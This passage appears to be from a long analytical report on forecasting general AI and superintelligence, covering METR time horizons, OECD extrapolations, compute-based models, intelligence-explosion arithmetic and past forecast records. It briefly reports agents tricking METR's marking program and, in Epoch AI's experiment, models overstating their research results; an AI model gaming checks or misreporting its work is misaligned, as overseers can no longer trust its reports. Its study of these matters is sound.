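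Incentives are harder to measure. Legg and Hassabis work for a company that needs investors, customers and recruits to believe in what it's building. That is a reason to discount their dates, though perhaps not heavily, since Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. Commercial interests don't always produce early dates either, since Erdil co-founded an AI company himself. Independent forecasters have reputations to protect, which may make them cautious, because a professor who predicts general AI next year will soon look foolish if it fails to appear, while nobody will check a forecast of 2050 for decades.

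Forecasts also go out of date quickly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that follows well-known forecasters, found that most of them moved their dates later during 2025, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Metaculus community. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Someone comparing one person's forecast from December with another's from April could mistake such a change for a disagreement.

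LEAP's panellists had the same problem within a single round. When METR updated its figures on 8 May, three days before the round closed, the best measured time horizon at 80% reliability doubled. Late respondents could therefore take account of a much stronger model than early ones could. The panel's next two rounds covered other subjects, first the risks of AI and then its benefits, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The panel therefore gave its dates for general AI before GPT-6 Astra and the mathematical results of the autumn.

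## Dates calculated from trends and models

Some forecasters calculate a date from measurements such as METR's instead of asking a panel. These dates still depend on judgment, although they can look more objective than opinions. Forecasters have to choose the starting value, the shape of the curve and the level of ability that AI must reach, and any of these choices can move the date by years.

### How METR measures a time horizon

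*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. To measure it, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks such as training a classifier. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. AI agents then attempt each task six times with the same instructions, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the marking program.

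METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. A better model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ measures how fast the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the chance of success is 50% and 80%.

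For GPT-5, Hobbs and colleagues give time horizons of 137 minutes at 50% success and 26 minutes at 80%. Their text says 217 minutes in one place, apparently a slip for METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. Extending a curve through those two points to 99% success gives about half a minute. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99% because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

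*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, explores a simple explanation for the gap. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a task would take a person, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is then $\log_2 1.25 \approx 0.32$ of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but the measured 80% horizon is 26 minutes. GPT-5 therefore fails more often on short tasks than a constant risk predicts and, according to the fitted curve, less often on long ones.

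A 50% horizon also averages over tasks on which a model's success rate varies widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks are in each group can get much more use out of the model than "50%" suggests.

### What the measure leaves out

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people. METR's human testers also start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an employee who knows the code could often do a "two-hour" task in much less time.

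The tasks are less messy than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* discusses differences that Kwa and colleagues themselves list: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when a person judges the work as a whole instead of an automatic check.

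Witkin also objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. This affects the level of the curve more than its slope. If every human time were twice too long, correcting the error would halve every horizon and delay every projected date by one doubling time, or seven months at the older rate. An error that grew with task length would be worse, because it would distort the doubling time itself. That is a real danger, since METR has the least human data on long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

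### The OECD's extrapolation

Hobbs and colleagues start from GPT-5, released in August 2025, and a doubling time of seven months. They stop at tasks of one month, or 43,830 minutes, because they think the measure loses its meaning beyond that. From 26 minutes at 80% success, the distance is

$$n = \log_2\frac{43{,}830}{26} \approx 10.7 \text{ doublings.}$$

If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before, the total time in months is

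$$7 \cdot \frac{1-r^n}{1-r},$$

or simply $7n$ when $r = 1$. The OECD paper's accelerating scenario makes each doubling 10% quicker, so $r = 0.9$, and its slowing scenario makes each 30% slower, so $r = 1.3$.

The paper's month is a calendar month of 730 hours, including nights and weekends. A person on a 40-hour week works about 173 hours a month, so the threshold equals more than four months of full-time work. The last column of the table uses a full-time working month instead.

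| Each doubling takes | Months to 730 hours | Date | Date for 173 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 47 | July 2029 | February 2029 |
| The same time | 75 | November 2031 | August 2030 |
| 30% more time | 365 | January 2056 | June 2042 |

All the dates in the table come from the same measurement of the same model. The data up to August 2025 can't show which row is right because the curves barely differ at first: after two doublings, the fastest is less than three months ahead of the slowest. The definition of "month" hardly affects the date on the fast curve but changes it by more than 13 years on the slow one.

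On the accelerating curve with $r = 0.9$, the total time can never exceed $7/(1-0.9) = 70$ months, however many doublings are included. AI would therefore handle tasks of any length by June 2031, five months before the steady curve reaches one-month tasks. Forecasters who use such curves argue that going from one-year to two-year projects requires fewer new skills than going from one hour to two, which is plausible. But when METR tested several curve shapes on models released up to March 2025, a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date.

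Hobbs and colleagues also say that their accelerating scenario could arrive by 2037 without any acceleration. That date is for the whole scenario, which covers seven types of task, so it doesn't contradict the table's November 2031, which is for software only. They also give 2034 if each doubling is 3% quicker and 2027 if each is 30% quicker. About 20 doublings of seven months would reproduce all three dates, but 10.7 would not. Starting from 26 minutes, 20 doublings would mean tasks of about 50 years, far past the point at which Hobbs and colleagues stop trusting the measure.

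### What happened next

In the OECD's stalling scenario, the horizon doubles from its 2025 value and then stops rising. For software at 80% success, that ceiling is 52 minutes. The best model had already reached 1.5 hours by April 2026, and in May METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes. The horizon grew from its 2025 value to that length in nine months, whereas the accelerating curve wouldn't have reached it until February 2027 and the steady curve until April 2027.

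Some of that speed came from a change in the tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. GPT-5's estimated 50% horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper. If GPT-5's 80% horizon rose in proportion, the starting point would be about 40 minutes and the stalling scenario's ceiling would be 80 minutes. April's figure of 1.5 hours would still have been slightly above that ceiling, but the horizon would have doubled about every four months instead of every three.

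METR's doubling time also depends heavily on the period. With the new tasks it is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These rates are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend. Starting again from 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, they give the following dates for software tasks at 80% success:

| Doubling time | 173 hours | 730 hours |
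|---|---|---|
| 196 days | June 2029 | July 2030 |
| 131 days | June 2028 | March 2029 |
| 89 days | October 2027 | April 2028 |

The middle row seems the most sensible choice. The longest period includes years when models could do almost no tasks longer than a minute, and the shortest relies on few models and may reflect a temporary burst. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, argues that the recent growth of about tenfold a year is such a burst, caused by developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and that it will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizeable share of compute. Hobbs and colleagues report a similar estimate, with compute for reinforcement learning growing tenfold a year until about 2026 and then about fourfold, the same rate as training compute in general.

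Experienced forecasters have had trouble with the same choice. At the start of 2026 the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on AI timelines, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours and that she added a little in case growth had sped up. A month later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

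### Error bars and longer tasks

Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% confidence interval for that 12-hour figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower. That is 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval is wide because a good estimate needs many tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. When METR added Mythos in May, it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

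METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but climbed almost steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model predicted success on tasks not used to fit it better than METR's did.

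This affects the OECD's calculation because its starting value of 26 minutes is near the end of the flat stretch. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o, from 2024, had an 80% success rate on 2-minute tasks, so the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was almost entirely in the range where longer tasks were hardly any harder. That rise therefore overstates how much the models improved. The gains since August 2025 are more impressive because they come from the range where difficulty increases with length.

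Every date in the two tables depends on the relationship holding beyond METR's longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours, and it may not. Tasks of 200 hours might be scarcely harder for a model than tasks of 30, in which case the horizon would increase suddenly. Or they might require something that no shorter task does, such as noticing after three weeks that the original plan was wrong, and the horizon would stop increasing.

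METR has since moved to longer tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the update, relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Anyone who adds the new measurements to the old trend line will have to allow for the change of tasks, as in January.

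### Models that start from inputs

Another kind of calculation estimates when the inputs to AI, mainly compute and better algorithms, will be sufficient. The best-known early example is Cotra's 2020 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford it.

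Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Her lowest estimate was the roughly $10^{24}$ operations a human brain performs while growing to adulthood, and her highest was the roughly $10^{41}$ performed by all nervous systems in evolutionary history. She based several estimates in between on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She weighted each estimate, added assumptions about falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets, and arrived at even odds of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

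The amount of computation required drives this date. If the effective compute that developers can afford grows by a factor of $g$ a year, each extra factor of ten in the requirement adds

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

years. Cotra's long-run assumptions amount to a $g$ of roughly 2.5, which makes a factor of ten worth two and a half years, and the 17 factors of ten between her extremes worth about 43. At the 14-fold yearly growth that recent trends in compute and algorithms imply, a factor of ten is worth about ten months and the whole range about 15 years. Faster growth in the inputs therefore brings the date forward and also makes it depend less on which biological comparison is right. The method still can't show that any of the comparisons is right, since nobody knows whether a brain's worth of computation is what intelligence needs.

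GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, adds a model of the economy. Spending on chips and research raises effective compute, which determines what share of tasks AI can do. Automating those tasks raises output, which pays for more chips. The date of full automation depends mostly on how much effective compute the user assumes it needs, the same unknown as in Cotra's report. The date also depends on investment. GATE assumes that investors spend whatever is best in the long run, which leads to far larger budgets than any real company has approved. Epoch AI offers GATE as a way to explore assumptions, so its dates are not Epoch AI's forecast.

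The AI Futures Project's model combines both approaches. It projects compute, human researchers and the help AI gives them, and estimates progress in algorithms from these. It then uses METR's measurements to convert the result into a time horizon for coding. Coding counts as fully automated when the horizon reaches a length the user chooses. Later stages cover the rest of AI research.

The assumptions that matter most are the time horizon that full automation of coding requires and whether successive doublings get easier. Raising the requirement from one year of work to ten adds 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at a steady 131 days each. It adds less if doublings keep getting quicker, and can add decades if they slow down. In the project's update for the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for automated coding about a year and a half earlier, after METR's new task set and the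 12-hour horizon measured for Opus 4.6. Automated coding is well short of general AI, though headlines often treat the two as the same.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version by one of its researchers. It leaves out time horizons and relates effective compute directly to the share of AI research that machines can do. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for more than 99% automation of AI research is late 2032. The simpler model is much easier to understand, but its result depends on the share of research that AI can already do, which is hard to measure.

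### From task length to general ability

Even if the software calculation is right and AI can reliably do month-long programming projects by 2028 or 2029, Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this would be little evidence of general intelligence. He says a model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do most of what people do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing the plot sensibly. He also says that success half the time is a low bar for work that people have to rely on. METR agrees with both factual points, and its figures for 80% success only partly address the second.

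One reply is that other abilities are following similar curves. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, with less reliable data. Hobbs and colleagues list the results, and the last column below extends them at a steady rate from August 2025 to the OECD's calendar month:

| Type of task | 50% horizon | Doubling time | Reaches 730 hours |
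|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | 2026 |
| Mathematics | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 2027 |
| Software | 137 minutes | 7 months | 2030 |
| Computer use | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 2030 |
| Web navigation | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 2031 |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 2032 |
| Driving | 93 minutes | 20 months | 2040 |

The similarity is real but easy to overrate. No exam question takes a month, so the first row has no clear meaning by the end. METR itself points out that solving a thousand one-hour problems isn't a thousand-hour task, because each problem can be solved separately. In some fields the method fails altogether. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies which found that the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI's success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If models fail at short tasks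 about as often as at long ones, there is no meaningful horizon to extrapolate.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend in task length with work inside AI companies. He calculates from the companies' data that their own models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolating METR's trend gives lengths 33 times as great for OpenAI and 41 times as great for Google.

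Much of that gap may come from how the two sides measure time. METR times people who are new to the task, while an AI company's researchers know their own code, and Naam accepts that an expert can be up to ten times faster. Allowing for that would leave a three- or fourfold gap, which the messiness of real work could easily explain. Naam also argues that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts, which the difference in measuring time can't explain. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason to distrust the level of METR's curve as a guide to real jobs, but a weaker reason to expect progress to stop.

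Tests of judgement support the sceptics more directly. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of ability.

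The best argument for starting a forecast from software is that AI could bring the date forward without being good at everything. If it speeds up AI research, other fields may progress sooner than their own trends suggest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, mostly because of AI. But the date then depends on how much the speedup in research helps with work that is hard to check, which time horizons don't measure.

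Without such help, the date of general AI depends on the field where AI advances most slowly. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the hardest desk work trails software by a factor of 1,000, it is ten doublings behind. At seven months per doubling, it would reach any given task length about six years after software. At the pace of driverless cars, the delay would be nearly 17 years. LEAP's experts seem to expect a similar gap, of about twenty years, between eight-hour software tasks and general AI.

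## How long the step from human level to far beyond it could take

Faster AI research would bring general AI sooner and could also take AI from human level to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the most capable people at most or all tasks. Some forecasters expect that step to take about a year, while others expect it to take decades. If it took twenty years, a government could observe general AI in use and correct its rules before much stronger AI arrived, but within a single year it would have to rely on its existing rules.

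### From Good's machine to a software loop

The argument for a short interval dates from 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff applied the idea to hardware in 1985. Suppose AI takes over chip design, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The doubling times add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, and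 treats the infinity as a sign that something outside the model must intervene first.

In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the idea under the name recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that he meant changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. Getting better at writing emails, for example, would not help a model build a better successor. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Bostrom also argued that such a process could lead to an intelligence explosion, while Chollet and other critics expected diminishing returns to prevent one.

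Today's version of the intelligence explosion argument usually leaves out hardware growth, because chip factories take years to build. It assumes that the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed while AI improves the software, so that the same chips can do more research. This leads to an explosion only if AI can do the research, extra effort yields progress faster than new ideas get harder to find, and the researchers, human or artificial, have enough computing power for experiments.

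The self-improvement loop starts when AI can do AI research, which may not be when AI becomes general. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes plumbing and nursing, so AI could be far better than people at research years before it reached HLMI, and superintelligence might then follow HLMI almost at once. Legg's minimal AGI only has to match an ordinary adult, and most adults couldn't run an AI laboratory, so the interval between minimal AGI and superintelligence would include the time AI took to become a good researcher.

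### The returns to research

Economists reduce the second condition to one number, $r$, the returns to research. Let $S$ be the quality of the software, measured by how much research a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let $E$ be all the research effort so far. The model assumes

$$S \propto E^r.$$

To double $S$, researchers have to multiply $E$ by $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling costs $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before. But AI is doing the research, and after each doubling the same chips do twice as much of it. Each doubling therefore takes

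$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the previous one. If $r$ is 1.4, the factor is 0.82 and progress speeds up. If $r$ is 0.7, it is 1.35 and progress slows down. The table assumes a first doubling of six months and follows the software through ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement.

| $r$ | Change per doubling | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 7 years | 27 years |
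| 1 | None | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 1 month | 2.4 years |

The step from human level to far beyond it could be short even without an explosion. People often treat $r = 1$ as the line between an explosion and a fizzle, but $r$ only determines how the pace of progress changes, not how fast it is to begin with. If automated research started so quickly that the first doubling took one month, then even with $r$ at 0.7, the software would improve 32-fold in ten months before the slowdown became severe.

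The model also assumes that improving an AI is equivalent to running more copies of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A thousandfold gain in $S$ means a thousand times as much research labour from the same chips. It does not necessarily mean a much more intelligent system, which is what matters for superintelligence.

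### How well anyone knows $r$

Researchers estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli puts software efficiency growth at 0.92 a year and research effort growth at 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale, which gives an $r$ of 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson for several areas of AI, Davidson and Houlden for computer vision, Erdil and colleagues for chess programs, and Ho and Whitfill for language models and vision.

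| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above 1. The uncertainty is greater than these ranges suggest, because if the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold improvement would take anywhere from 17 months to about 1,800 years across Tadepalli's range.

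For the estimates in the table, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort by the number of published papers. This leaves out ideas that language-model researchers borrowed from other fields, such as a design feature of today's models inspired by work on vision. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff numbers and compute spending instead, they got an $r$ of about 0.96, just below 1 instead of above it. But that measure ignores academic research, whose inputs have probably grown more slowly, so the true value could be higher.

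One commenter on Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worried that readers would mistake its formal presentation for evidence. That worry seems right about the whole literature, because the equations help identify which assumptions matter but can't make up for the missing data.

Tadepalli's own model splits the condition in two. Both efficiency (how much research each chip can do on automated tasks) and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still left to humans limit the pace of research, while capability gains alone leave the same chips to cover more and more tasks. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen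 for the inputs. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

The optimism about capability relies on METR's time horizons, though. In the model, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people can still do. At 131 days per doubling, that work would shrink to about 1% of its present amount in less than two years. This assumes that longer tasks are harder, but choosing a promising idea can be quick and still very difficult.

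### What AI did for AI research in 2026

The most detailed evidence on whether AI can do the research comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate without human help doubled to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, but only 35% at launching one and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

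Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) says OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which jobs to hand over. People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, but for GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, one pretraining researcher credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with key insights.

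In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning, and that tasks which resist automation could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time. If agents did 46% of all research work and people did the rest at their old speed, output per person could rise at most 1.85-fold, which is too small a speed-up to count as an explosion.

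The amount of work OpenAI's agents do has grown much faster than the capability of its models. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the agents' daily work per researcher rose from the equivalent of half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. OpenAI's version of a model capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year Epoch AI measured from late 2024. The difference is modest, and the two figures cover different periods. It is also too early to expect a much larger gain, because agents took on most of this work only after May and their contributions take time to reach a finished model.

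Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although it wrote most of the lab's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), and the lab credited its latest gains to more compute and investment. FutureSearch notes that the documentation for the lab's Gemini 4 Argon model lists the lab's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

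Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, in an interview reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more research effort each year to keep its old pace, and AI may now be supplying the extra effort. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI. That is harder to reconcile with Google DeepMind's account, unless the two companies use AI very differently.

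AI models have done poorly in tests of original research. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method.

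In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the papers' authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts this with benchmarks on which agents succeed because a program can check the answer. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the pattern matches what OpenAI's researchers report.

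Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, distinguish deep improvements from shallow ones. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people invented Muon, a new way of adjusting the model's parameters, which cut training time by 21%. In another task, an AI system produced a piece of low-level code for biology software that was more than 15% better than the best human versions. Expert engineers thought its strategy resembled that of the best human programmers but was better executed. Thousands of such refinements could add up to a lot, though they probably run out sooner than new ideas do.

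Forecasters have underestimated progress in at least the coding part of AI research. LEAP's fourth round, in November and December 2025, covered AI research because some experts expect it to lead to an intelligence explosion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of the 15 problems, when earlier models had solved three between them, but the forecast was still off by about five years.

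### Compute and slow experiments

Even an unlimited number of AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, using data on how the mix of chips and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed as their relative prices changed. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above 1, better planning can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress.

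Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted raw computing power. When they allowed for larger models needing larger experiments, they got −0.10, which is effectively zero and would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The second version describes the work more realistically, but the data are poorly suited to it. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

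The truth could lie between the two. In Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one example has an elasticity of about 0.83. If labour and compute start with equal weight, an unlimited supply of researchers could then speed up software progress by a factor of at most

$$0.5^{-5} = 32.$$

At that pace, ten years of software progress would take about four months. A limit on compute can therefore rule out an explosion without ruling out a very short interval. Ho and Whitfill's middle case is less favourable, because it cuts all their values of $r$ to about a third, which puts them below 1.

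Those who expect a short interval reply that the ratio of researchers to chips has already varied enormously without either input becoming a hard bottleneck. In the discussion of his post, Davidson found this argument persuasive against the simplest formula, but less persuasive if the scarce input is large experiments rather than raw compute. New chips won't help much in a fast scenario, because data centre capacity grows significantly over a decade but hardly at all over a few months. LEAP's median expert expected the capacity of the largest data centres to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030.

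Experiments also take time, however many researchers there are. In the row for $r = 1.4$, the tenth doubling takes a month, yet a large training run can last most of a year. Ord calls the time one feedback loop takes the generation time, and proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. An agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but designing a better training process takes months and replacing today's chip-making machines takes decades. Ord considers it more plausible that progress would speed up until the loops could get no shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

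This argument is more convincing against infinite improvement than against a short step from human level to far beyond it. If each generation of software took at least three months but doubled the quality, quality could still rise 16-fold a year. Slow experiments would stretch the step to decades only if each one also yielded little.

### What software alone cannot reach

A fast loop could still stop short of superintelligence. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of neural networks and the lack of training data in fields where people never write down what they know. Even unlimited computing power might not produce good judgement where nobody can score the answers. The accelerating version of METR's trend reaches an infinite time horizon in 2031, but Ord points out that this would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's set.

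Progress in physical work is slower still. In the OECD's accelerating scenario, Hobbs and colleagues expect robots to lag behind people in most physical jobs unless developers build them for a specific job. AI that was superhuman at engineering could design better robots, but people would still have to build the factories and test the machines. The step from human level to superintelligence could therefore take much longer if superintelligence is defined to include physical skill. The longer interval offers governments little reassurance, because AI that surpassed people only at research, persuasion and computer security would already be very hard to control.

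### A year or decades

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, by which time AI would be making AI research go 2,000 times as fast. The forecast's range runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and according to a disclaimer from December 2025, it relies substantially on intuition. The evidence from 2026 fits the early stages of the forecast better than the later ones. Agents are quickly taking over research tasks, but nobody has shown that they can supply the ideas.

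Erdil, who gives an explosion before 2029 only about a 20% chance, can point to this gap and to the chess estimate, which he worked on and which is the lowest in the table. Someone who expects a short interval could answer that chess programming was a mature field whose easy gains had already been made, and that the estimate for language models is more than twice as high. That reply is reasonable, but the estimate for language models falls below 1 after even a moderate adjustment for scarce compute.

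An interval of a few years seems easier to defend than one of months or decades. For the step to take only months, AI would have to generate good ideas, research would have to keep yielding gains and small experiments would have to replace large ones, all at about the same time. For it to take decades, automated research would have to add very little, even though it could begin with far more labour than human laboratories have ever had. Better measurements could narrow the range. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would show whether the loop was getting shorter.

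## How well past forecasts of AI have done

Nobody can score a forecast of superintelligence yet, but people have predicted dates for lesser AI milestones since at least 1950, and many of those dates have passed. The forecasters who did best on those milestones may not be the most reliable on general AI.

### Early predictions

In 1950 Alan Turing expected computers to pass his conversation test 30% of the time by 2000, as Armstrong and Sotala recall in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). GPT-4.5 passed 73% of the time in March 2025, so Turing's forecast was about 25 years too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Other forecasts were too late. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took nineteen.

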